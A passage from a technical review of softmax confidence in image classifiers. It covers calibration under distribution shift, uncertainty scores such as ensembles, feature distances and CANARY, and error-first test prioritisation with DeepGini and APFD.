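| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
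| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

With the usual training, confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones but still far above 0.1, the value when all ten classes seem equally likely. Training with noise eliminated this overconfidence on noise and largely eliminated it on house numbers. It made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10, so the high confidence on those images probably has a different cause.

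### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC between 75% and 99%, where 50% is chance. They also report that methods designed for this purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. These figures do not measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones.

One is the even spacing of the weights, which leaves more room between the classes for images that belong to none of them. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three handwritten digits with its last-layer weights frozen in various arrangements, then showed it pictures of clothing. Accuracy on the digits was at least 99.2% with every arrangement, but the AUROC was 98.9% with even spacing and between 69.5% and 73.6% with three deliberately poor arrangements.

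The other reason is that a deep network acts as a filter. It learns to extract the features that distinguish its own classes, and an image without them tends to produce weak features or unusual combinations of features. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and then fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable traces of digits.

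They summarise both effects in an approximate formula for K classes:

$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\, e^{-s\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + m\right)}}$$

Here s is the overall strength of the features, and m, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well their combination matches the nearest class. With ten classes, a strength of 10 and a match of 0.9, confidence is 0.9996. Halving only the strength lowers confidence to 0.946, reducing only the match to 0.5 lowers it to 0.980, and making both changes lowers it to 0.702. Confidence does fall for unfamiliar images, but an image has to be quite unfamiliar in both respects before its confidence drops below a threshold of 0.9.

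The formula is also consistent with Hein and colleagues' theorem, because multiplying the pixels by ever larger numbers raises s without limit. Real unfamiliar images, however, tend to lower s. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports the related finding that, as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is roughly the best guess the network could make without seeing the input, which for ten equally common classes is 0.1 for each.

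Pearce and colleagues then asked why softmax confidence still fails as often as it does. In extrapolation, an unfamiliar image lands beyond the training images in feature space, where confidence is even higher. In feature overlap, it lands among them. To separate the two, they compared entropy with a score based on how densely the training images fill the surrounding feature space. They attributed the improvement from the density score to extrapolation and whatever that score still missed to overlap. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

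| Training data | AUROC with entropy | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 88.7 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table lists 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but its other figures imply 10.7. Overlap caused larger losses on average and on all three datasets of real photographs, while extrapolation caused larger losses on the digit and clothing datasets. The division is rough because any fault in the density score counts as overlap, and the extrapolation column includes losses from familiar images that are ambiguous and rightly have low confidence.

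Overlap is harder to repair after training. Suppose the braking network, which learned only "cow" and "not cow", extracts the same features from a fallen tree as from an empty road. It will then label both "not cow" with the same confidence, and no other score computed from those features could distinguish them.

Richer features may help softmax confidence detect unfamiliar data. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on five specialised datasets, the average AUROC with entropy rose to 99.5%. But the datasets included satellite images, pets and flowers, which are easy to tell apart, so the test was probably easier. The researchers caution that their results do not address calibration and may not extend to other kinds of unfamiliar data.

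### An argument that uncertainty scores must fail

Ulmer and Cinà reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year. Hein and colleagues scaled the whole input, whereas Ulmer and Cinà let a single feature grow without limit, roughly as might happen if a hospital recorded one blood test in the wrong units. They proved that the uncertainty score settles at a fixed level as the feature grows, assuming that every logit depends at least slightly on that feature in the last region the input enters. If the feature also affects each class's logit at a different rate, MSP approaches 1.

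The result covers MSP, entropy and two measures of disagreement among several networks. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such scores cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. The argument is strong for a single network because the most extreme inputs receive the highest confidence. It is weaker for a group of networks because their uncertainty may be fixed at a high level. If three of five networks become certain of "cow" and two become certain of "not cow", their disagreement is fixed at 0.673, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693, and the input is easy to flag. Ulmer and Cinà accept that a diverse group could succeed in theory but cite experiments in which such groups often fail.

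Their argument does not contradict Pearce and colleagues, because "far from the training data" has a different meaning in each paper. Ulmer and Cinà study numbers that can grow indefinitely, such as measurements in patient records, while Pearce and colleagues study unfamiliar pictures with ordinary pixel values. The second case is more relevant for a classifier that reads camera images. A simple check that each input lies within the range of the training data would catch many extreme measurements before they reached the network, but would not catch the fallen tree.

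Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their result extends to categorical inputs, whose values cannot grow, or to GELUs, a smooth alternative to ReLUs that many newer networks use.

### Not all networks are overconfident

The common claim that neural networks are overconfident comes largely from Guo and colleagues. Earlier research had found that small networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network from the 1990s with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The newer network was more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 16.5% before temperature scaling.

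Guo and colleagues suggest that overconfidence comes from minimising the training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network can do this for almost all its training images, but the extra confidence is not justified on new ones. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, with batch normalisation, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have proved what caused the poor calibration.

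If overconfidence comes from training, different training could remove it. By 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had found some of the newest image models to be among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found the opposite error in three more recent models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, these models were underconfident. The table compares ConvNeXt with an older vision transformer:

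| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

If ConvNeXt was underconfident throughout its range, its average confidence was about 77%. Before correction, it was more accurate than the other model but worse calibrated. After scaling with a single temperature, it was better calibrated too. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable in medicine, where caution is often safer. In a braking system, underconfidence could cause more unnecessary warnings.

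They did not test what causes the underconfidence, but the possible causes they suggest include network design, the size of the pretraining datasets, and methods that alter training images or labels. Some evidence supports the last of these. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) discusses underconfidence caused by mixup. CutMix, a related method, pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels. Correcting those labels reduced average ECE from 8.75% to 3.27% in *OA-CutMix* (2026). ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so this result shows that the training recipe affects calibration but not that CutMix causes underconfidence.

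Some recent models are still overconfident. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun (2026) tested three families of models that answer questions about medical images and found overconfidence at sizes from 2 to 38 billion parameters. Different prompting methods did not resolve it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 55.6% of 2,000 questions about photographs correctly, with an average confidence of 0.999. The high confidence may come partly from how the test combined word probabilities over very short answers, but a score that hardly varies is useless for ranking whatever the cause. By contrast, Adler and colleagues (2026), in a study also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, found no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence in time-series forecasting models.

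### When a correction makes calibration worse

Hekler and colleagues also tested their models on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. The three older models became more overconfident as the corruption got worse. The newer ones became less accurate but better calibrated.

The improvement came from two errors cancelling out. Corruption generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, and the newer models started with confidence that was too low. Temperature scaling removes that initial underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the effect of corruption. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77% on clear images, and temperature scaling raises the confidence to 86%. Heavy fog then cuts accuracy to 60%. The original confidence might fall to 62%, close to the actual accuracy, while the scaled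 confidence might fall only to 72%.

The experiments followed this pattern. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5, and the more elaborate corrections also raised it. An engineer who checked the corrected scores only on clear images would not have seen this.

Hekler and colleagues found similar results on photographs without artificial corruption. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection gathered in the same way as the original, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037 and that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-A, a much harder collection, correction made ConvNeXt's calibration worse. It still helped the older vision transformer and ResNet-50, probably because it lowered their confidence, which was too high to begin with. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ResNet-50, though, since ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because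 ResNet-50 gets them wrong.

The newer models generally had a lower ECE than the older ones, even after a harmful correction. Correction did the most harm to networks that started out underconfident. For EVA, every correction raised ECE even on ImageNet-V2, which is only a moderate shift.

### Medical and satellite images

The advantage of the newer models did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on four medical datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound images to 109,309 retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Temperature scaling worked well on skin images but helped less on the other three.

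When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar photographs, not from the architecture. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation but does not rule out others, because the medical tasks also differ from ImageNet in number of classes and amount of data.

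Satellite image classifiers can become overconfident when image quality drops. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features. Fifteen were pretrained, and the other used random filters as a baseline. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a final layer on each of four classification datasets. On clear images, average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04. When they added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, almost every network became overconfident. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy had dropped from 84% to 34%, and 15 of the 16 networks had an ECE above 0.2. Motion blur at the same level had less effect, with average accuracy at 66% and ECE below 0.2 for 13 networks.

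This is compatible with Hekler and colleagues' result on ImageNet, because the satellite classifiers were already close to calibrated on clear images and had little underconfidence to offset the effect of the shift. But it shows that good calibration on clear images does not ensure good calibration under cloud. The 16 networks' ranking by ECE on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under moderate cloud (rank correlation 0.07). Temperature scaling fitted on clear images could not counteract the effect of cloud on calibration.

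Lehmann and colleagues' analysis suggests a mechanism similar to Pearce and colleagues' feature overlap. Lehmann's team scored how similarly each encoder arranged the features of clear and corrupted images, where 1 means no change. Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images scored about 0.82, against 0.61 for those trained on everyday photographs. Although their features changed less, the satellite and aerial encoders lost just as much of the information needed for the task, and their confidence hardly changed when images were corrupted. About 14% of their predictions were wrong despite a confidence above 0.9 and an unusually large change in features, compared with 6% for the encoders trained on everyday photographs. The evidence is correlational and comes from only 15 encoders.

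Under the heaviest cloud, the networks were right only 15% of the time, yet a confidence threshold would have withheld almost none of their predictions.

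## Whether other uncertainty measures detect errors better

Other measures might respond to problems that maximum softmax probability (MSP) misses, such as heavy cloud. An engineer can run several networks, alter the image slightly and check whether the label changes, or measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. All of these need extra computation or storage, so they are worth using only if they catch errors that MSP doesn't.

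### What an ensemble adds

An ensemble is a group of networks, usually of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The system averages their softmax outputs and takes its label from the average. The networks should agree on inputs where the training data determine the answer but may disagree elsewhere, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Averaging hides this disagreement, but mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy, recovers it:

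$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here p_m is the output of member m, p̄ is the average output of all M members, and H is entropy. With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits. These three ensembles all have an average output of (0.5, 0.5) for "cow" and "not cow":

| Members' outputs | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
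| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The uncertainty is all aleatoric in the first row, mixed in the second and all epistemic in the third.

The MSP of the average is 0.5 in every row, so any sensible threshold withholds all three predictions, and mutual information does not change that decision. Mutual information may still help in choosing a remedy, such as a closer photograph for the first image or more training examples for the third.

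Mutual information is a risky error detector when used alone. It is 0 both when all ensemble members output (0.5, 0.5) and when they all output (1, 0), so ranking by mutual information would place a completely ambiguous image level with one that every member classifies with full confidence.

Training several networks takes several times as much compute as training one. Monte Carlo dropout instead trains one network and runs it many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time and treating the runs as members of an ensemble.

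### Benchmarks in which softmax was hard to beat

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence scores on familiar images, corrupted images, new subclasses of known classes and entirely new classes. No method it took from the literature beat the softmax scores across this range. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, lower is better) for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The last three rows use averages over 50 dropout runs.

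| Score | Familiar images | Corrupted images | House numbers (new classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, one run | 0.0056 | 0.0930 | 0.429 |
| MSP of the average | 0.0052 | 0.0814 | 0.438 |
| Average entropy | 0.0055 | 0.0806 | 0.429 |
| Mutual information | 0.0057 | 0.0882 | 0.453 |

Averaging helped on corrupted images, though part of the gain may come from better accuracy, which AURC also rewards. Jaeger and colleagues count the averaged MSP as a softmax baseline too, so their result is about which score to compute and does not show that one run is as good as fifty. Dropout also made results worse for a vision transformer on shifted tissue images, raising the AURC of MSP from 0.0625 to 0.304.

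Mutual information did worse than average entropy in every column, even on new classes, where epistemic uncertainty should matter most. On CIFAR-100, however, it was slightly ahead on house numbers (0.535 against 0.544). Jaeger and colleagues conclude that, in practice, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could not be told apart by how well their measures detected failures.

Scores designed to spot unfamiliar images had a narrower use. One of them, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary together. These are the AURCs for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

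| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.0142 | 0.0214 |
| New subclasses | 0.0700 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted | 0.0690 | 0.0834 |
| New classes (TinyImageNet) | 0.255 | 0.222 |

The distance helped only with new classes. A classifier can still label an unusual photograph of a cow correctly, and a system that withholds the prediction because the photograph is unusual loses a correct answer. Many mistakes also happen on images that look normal.

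Rounding also weakened the softmax baseline. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads by about 17, so all such predictions tie. This happened to 82% of the transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%, a larger improvement than most new scores offer. In some published comparisons, new scores may therefore have beaten an artificially weak baseline.

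*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested nine scores on six datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The scores included ones based on ensembles, dropout, distances between features and a second network trained to predict the classifier's errors. None consistently beat MSP on images similar to the training data. A score could still beat MSP on one dataset, but an engineer could not know in advance which score would.

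The two benchmarks agree despite using different measures. Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC because it also rewards accuracy, and Bernhardt and colleagues chose AUROC because it does not. The choice of measure matters most for ensembles, which are usually more accurate than single networks and can be worth using for that reason alone.

### Altering the image

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether predictions that change when the image is slightly altered, such as by a two-degree rotation, are more likely to be wrong. They applied six mild changes to each image: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score gives equal weight to the share of altered images that keep the original label and to how little the confidence changes.

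On convolutional networks with frozen weights and a newly trained final layer, MSP detected errors with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for consistency. Using the share of unchanged labels alone gave 0.700. Consistency was also 8 to 15 times slower than MSP.

A short argument explains most of this. Let γ be the top logit's lead over its closest rival, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes. For another class to overtake, its logit must gain at least γ on the top one. The difference between two entries of Δ is at most √2 times the length of Δ, so a changed label requires

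$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

With a lead of 2, for example, a Δ of length 1 cannot change the label, because √2 is only 1.41.

Whether the label changes thus depends on the lead and on how far the logits move. The original output already contains the lead, so consistency can add information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same lead. Kalita and Singh found that, among images with similar leads, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

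Noisy images were an exception. Noise raised the networks' confidence in wrong labels, and blurring removed some of the noise, so a prediction that changed after blurring was probably caused by the noise. On four kinds of noise, a score from blurring alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the lead. Using this in a deployed system is harder, because a combination of consistency and confidence needed labelled examples of noise to be useful. When Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on clean images, its advantage on noisy ones shrank to 0.009, and when they fitted it on other kinds of corruption, the advantage was 0.002.

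Consistency also helped against attacks that raise confidence in a wrong label. It separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, while MSP scored 0.37, worse than chance. At twice the attack strength, an attacker who also optimised for stability lowered consistency's AUROC to 0.09, but only 6% of those attacks still changed the label.

Averaging a network's outputs over altered copies of an image detected errors better than measuring how much those outputs disagreed. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. In a second group of 13 networks, the two methods tied. Ensembles of five final layers barely improved AUROC (0.854 compared with 0.851), but their members shared all their features, so this is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks.

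### When a feature distance makes the ranking worse

A distance in feature space is an attractive second signal because it needs only one run of the network. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used a classifier with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from each image's features to the average features of its predicted class. Logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 labelled images, combined the signals into an estimated chance of error.

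| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 |

Adding the distance quadrupled the errors among the most trusted half of the predictions. When the system accepted 90% of the images, the difference almost disappeared.

Adding the distance did not have to worsen the ranking, since the regression could have given it a weight of zero. Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that the ranking got worse because the regression is fitted to produce accurate error probabilities rather than a good ranking. Most correct predictions have MSP values close to 1, so even a modest distance term can reorder them. Consistent with this, the combination with distance had a lower expected calibration error (0.019 against 0.026) despite its worse ranking.

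Combining entropy with distance also gave worse results when choosing a threshold. With 250 labelled images for choosing it, a threshold on entropy accepted about 71% of test images under a statistical guarantee of at most 5% errors, while no threshold on the combination could meet that guarantee. With 1,000 labelled images, entropy accepted 84.8% and the combination 80.6%. This was one training run on one dataset with a very simple distance, so the result is stronger evidence against combining measures carelessly than against using distances.

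### CANARY

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers an explanation for why feature distances often detect errors no better than MSP. Training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions of feature space that the final layer uses. A distance over all the features mostly measures those same differences, which MSP already reflects.

One score measures how typical an image's features are. Comparing the image with its predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, raised the score's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with MSP.

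Their detector, CANARY, looks for what MSP leaves out. It does not retrain the classifier, and it works in four steps.

1. **Residual.** CANARY finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them. For a vision transformer with 768 features, 256 dimensions remain.
2. **Neighbour distance.** It measures the distance d from the image's residual to the 100th-nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
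3. **Percentile.** It replaces d with s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images whose distance is larger. It converts MSP to a percentile s_m in the same way, so that high values of both suggest a correct label.
4. **Weighted combination.** It adds the logarithms of the two percentiles:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

The weight w is the one that gives the best AUROC on clean validation images, and it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95.

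Suppose image A has percentiles of 0.60 for MSP and 0.50 for the residual, and image B has 0.70 and 0.05. MSP alone ranks B higher. With a weight of 0.8 on MSP, A scores −0.55 and B scores −0.88, so B drops below A because its features are unusual for its predicted class. With a weight of 0.95, A scores −0.52 and B scores −0.49, so B still ranks higher. When the weight is high, the residual can reverse MSP's ranking only if the two images' MSP percentiles are close or the residual is extremely unusual.

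Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks under 77 shifts each, which makes 385 settings. CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of them by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss of AUROC was 0.0002. The improvements were small too. These are averages over the 77 shifts for three of the networks:

| Network | AUROC with MSP | AUROC with CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
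| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

A gain of 0.0008 in AUROC means that a net 8 more of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction are ordered correctly. The largest gains came on natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, AUROC for a network called Swin-B rose from 0.820 to 0.839. But 375 of the 385 settings are artificial corruptions, so the headline count is weak evidence about natural shifts.

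The gains were larger where MSP ranked clean images less well. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in fine-tuning had clean AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865, and CANARY raised their AUROCs under shift by 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points, respectively. An engineer could therefore use clean AUROC to estimate the benefit before installing CANARY, although the pattern comes from nine networks and has not been proved.

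CANARY stands out from its competitors more for its reliability than for its average gain. TrustScore, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, lowered AUROC by up to 0.133. The strongest competitor on these networks, which combines softmax with overall residual size, lowered it by up to 0.039. On CIFAR-100, however, a different distance-based score beat CANARY on average for both networks tested.

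The residual step may matter less than the explanation implies. Whether the step removed no directions or up to half of them, the combined AUROC on Swin-B changed by less than 0.001, while the gains over MSP on that network were between 0.0065 and 0.019. Shin and Kim take this as support for their account, because MSP already contains whatever the step removes. The result also suggests that most of the benefit comes from comparing an image with its neighbours in the predicted class and from choosing the weight to improve the ranking, neither of which *ShiftGuard* did.

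CANARY cannot detect a misclassified image if its features are typical of the wrong class. Pearce and colleagues found this kind of feature overlap in real photographs. The fallen tree is an example of it, because its features in the network resemble those of an empty road.

### Separate thresholds for unfamiliar images and ordinary errors

CANARY combines two signals into one number, so a high MSP can make up for unusual features. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (March 2026), Li, Sha and colleagues instead proposed a system that accepts a prediction only if a familiarity score and a confidence score each pass a separate threshold. It therefore rejects an unfamiliar image even if the MSP is high, and also rejects a familiar image if it is too ambiguous to pass the confidence threshold.

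One evaluation mixed familiar test images with unfamiliar ones and counted every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, adding a nearest-neighbour distance to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) from 0.368 to 0.335 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, such as digits and textures. AURC fell only from 0.203 to 0.197 when the unfamiliar images were small photographs similar to the training images.

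These figures are optimistic. At each level of coverage, the measure takes the lowest error rate that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test images, so a second score can never make the result worse. A fairer test chose thresholds on one set of images and applied them to another. The unfamiliar images were CIFAR-10 photographs in the first set and handwritten digits in the second. The familiarity score was ReAct, which limits unusually large features before computing the logits. The table shows F1, which rewards accepting many correct predictions and few wrong or unfamiliar ones:

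| Rule | Thresholds from the first set | Best thresholds for the second set |
|---|---|---|
| MSP only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still improved on MSP by 1.6 points. But setting the two thresholds on the wrong kind of unfamiliar image lost 5.9 points, so better examples of what the system will encounter could have helped more than the second score did.

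### When a second score is worth its cost

Computing softmax in 64-bit arithmetic adds almost no computation, so it should come before any second score. An engineer can then measure how well MSP ranks labelled images like those the system will process. If it ranks them well, Shin and Kim's results suggest that a second score would add little. If it does not, the engineer can easily try a score such as CANARY, which needs about 0.6 GB of stored features for ImageNet and 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. The test has to use the engineer's own data, since Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark of medical classifiers under distribution shift in which no score was best across settings.

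Some measures may be too slow to use. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. If the classifier takes 5 milliseconds, a consistency check that is 8 to 15 times slower takes 40 to 75. Checking only low-confidence images would save time but leave high-confidence errors unchecked. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, Kalita and Singh's consistency score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.773 for the gap between the top two logits, which takes no extra time to compute.

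A familiarity score is more useful where the system could realistically encounter new kinds of object and the engineer has examples for setting the score's threshold. An ensemble is useful where its accuracy justifies the computation, or where the system can respond differently to ambiguity and to disagreement. For the fallen tree, the money would be better spent on a radar reading than on another score from the same camera features.

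## Choosing which unlabelled inputs to check first

A fleet of cars can record millions of road images, but nobody knows which ones the classifier got wrong until a person labels them. Labelling is slow and expensive. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. Test prioritisation orders unlabelled inputs to put likely errors first, so that annotators can find most of them even if the money runs out partway.

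The usual order is to check the least confident predictions first, because low confidence is the most readily available sign in an unlabelled pool that a prediction might be wrong. For errors that have already been identified, Dreossi and colleagues proposed starting with the most confident.

### The DeepGini score

Feng and colleagues score each input by one minus the sum of its squared softmax values:

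$$G = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^2$$

G is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax distribution differ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/K when all K classes are equally likely.

| Softmax values | Calculation | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) | 0.04 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1 − (0.1600 + 0.1225 + 0.0625) | 0.66 |

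An annotator would check the second image first.

With two classes, DeepGini, entropy and the margin all rank inputs in the same order as maximum softmax probability (MSP). With more classes, the orders can differ slightly. Feng and colleagues consider entropy almost equivalent to DeepGini, but prefer DeepGini because it is simpler.

### Measuring how early the errors come

The standard measure is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If n inputs include m errors, at positions o₁ to o_m in the order, then

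$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{o_1 + \dots + o_m}{nm} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

If we check the ten "cow" predictions from the earlier calibration and ranking example from least to most confident, the errors, at confidences of 0.52, 0.70 and 0.94, come first, third and eighth. This order has an APFD of 1 − 12/30 + 1/20 = 0.65, compared with an average of 0.5 for a random order.

Even a perfect order does not reach 1, because the errors cannot all be first. With an error rate r, the highest possible value is 1 − r/2, which is 0.85 here. If no scores tie, rearranging the formula gives

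$$\text{APFD} = \frac{r}{2} + (1-r) \times \text{AUROC}$$

For the ten predictions, APFD is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.714 = 0.65. APFD therefore measures the same ranking quality as AUROC, but on a scale that depends on the error rate. Feng and colleagues rescale APFD so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1, which makes it equal to AUROC.

### Simple scores against costlier ones

Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, trained four networks on one collection of handwritten digits and tested them on a newer one. They compared softmax entropy with dropout and with surprise adequacy. Surprise adequacy takes the distance from an input's features to the nearest training example of the predicted class, and divides it by the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. The results are percentages of the area that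 a perfect order would achieve:

| Network | Test accuracy | Softmax entropy | 100 dropout runs | Surprise adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.7% | 94.8 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| B | 89.7% | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| C | 86.1% | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| D | 72.9% | 87.9 | 88.0 | 88.1 |

The three methods performed almost equally, so the extra computation helped very little. All three worked worst on the least accurate network, and the gap is larger than the table's scores suggest, because a random order would score about 51 for network A but about 58 for network D. Converted to AUROC, the entropy results are roughly 0.95 for A and 0.86 for D.

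Byun and colleagues also tested two networks that steer a taxiing aircraft in a simulator. These output distances and angles instead of classes, so they have no softmax values to sort by. Dropout still worked, with scores between 75 and 86.

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with neuron coverage, which is borrowed from ordinary software testing. Software testers favour inputs that run parts of the program no earlier test has run. When testing a neural network, they favour inputs that activate many neurons, or neurons that earlier inputs did not activate. On one digit classifier, DeepGini scored 0.984 and took under half a second. No coverage method scored above 0.658, and some did worse than a random order.

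That was a weak set of rivals. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with 39 methods and 100 separately trained networks for each of four datasets. They confirmed that DeepGini beats coverage, but found no significant difference between DeepGini and MSP. These are some of their APFD values, in percent, with the time needed to order the digits:

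| Method | Digits | Corrupted digits | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| MSP | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.2 | 87.3 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| Dropout | 97.4 | 90.6 | – | 60.4 | 221 s |
| Surprise adequacy | 92.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 1,060 s |

The film reviews have only two classes, so the three softmax scores necessarily gave the same result. Dropout was ahead on corrupted digits but well behind on the reviews. The CIFAR-10 networks were wrong on about 31% of images, so even a perfect order would have scored only about 85, which partly explains why their score of 70.9 is so far below 98.2. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 0.80.

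Weiss and Tonella also found a flaw in the original tests. Feng and colleagues had added adversarial images to their test sets, and many attacks stop as soon as the classifier ranks a wrong class first, even by a small margin. The second-ranked class still has a high softmax value, so any uncertainty score easily flags the image. When the test sets used realistic corruptions instead, DeepGini's result on digits was more than ten percentage points lower.

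The scores helped less with choosing images for retraining. In the replication, retraining on images chosen by the softmax scores improved accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points more than retraining on randomly chosen images.

### Confident errors come last

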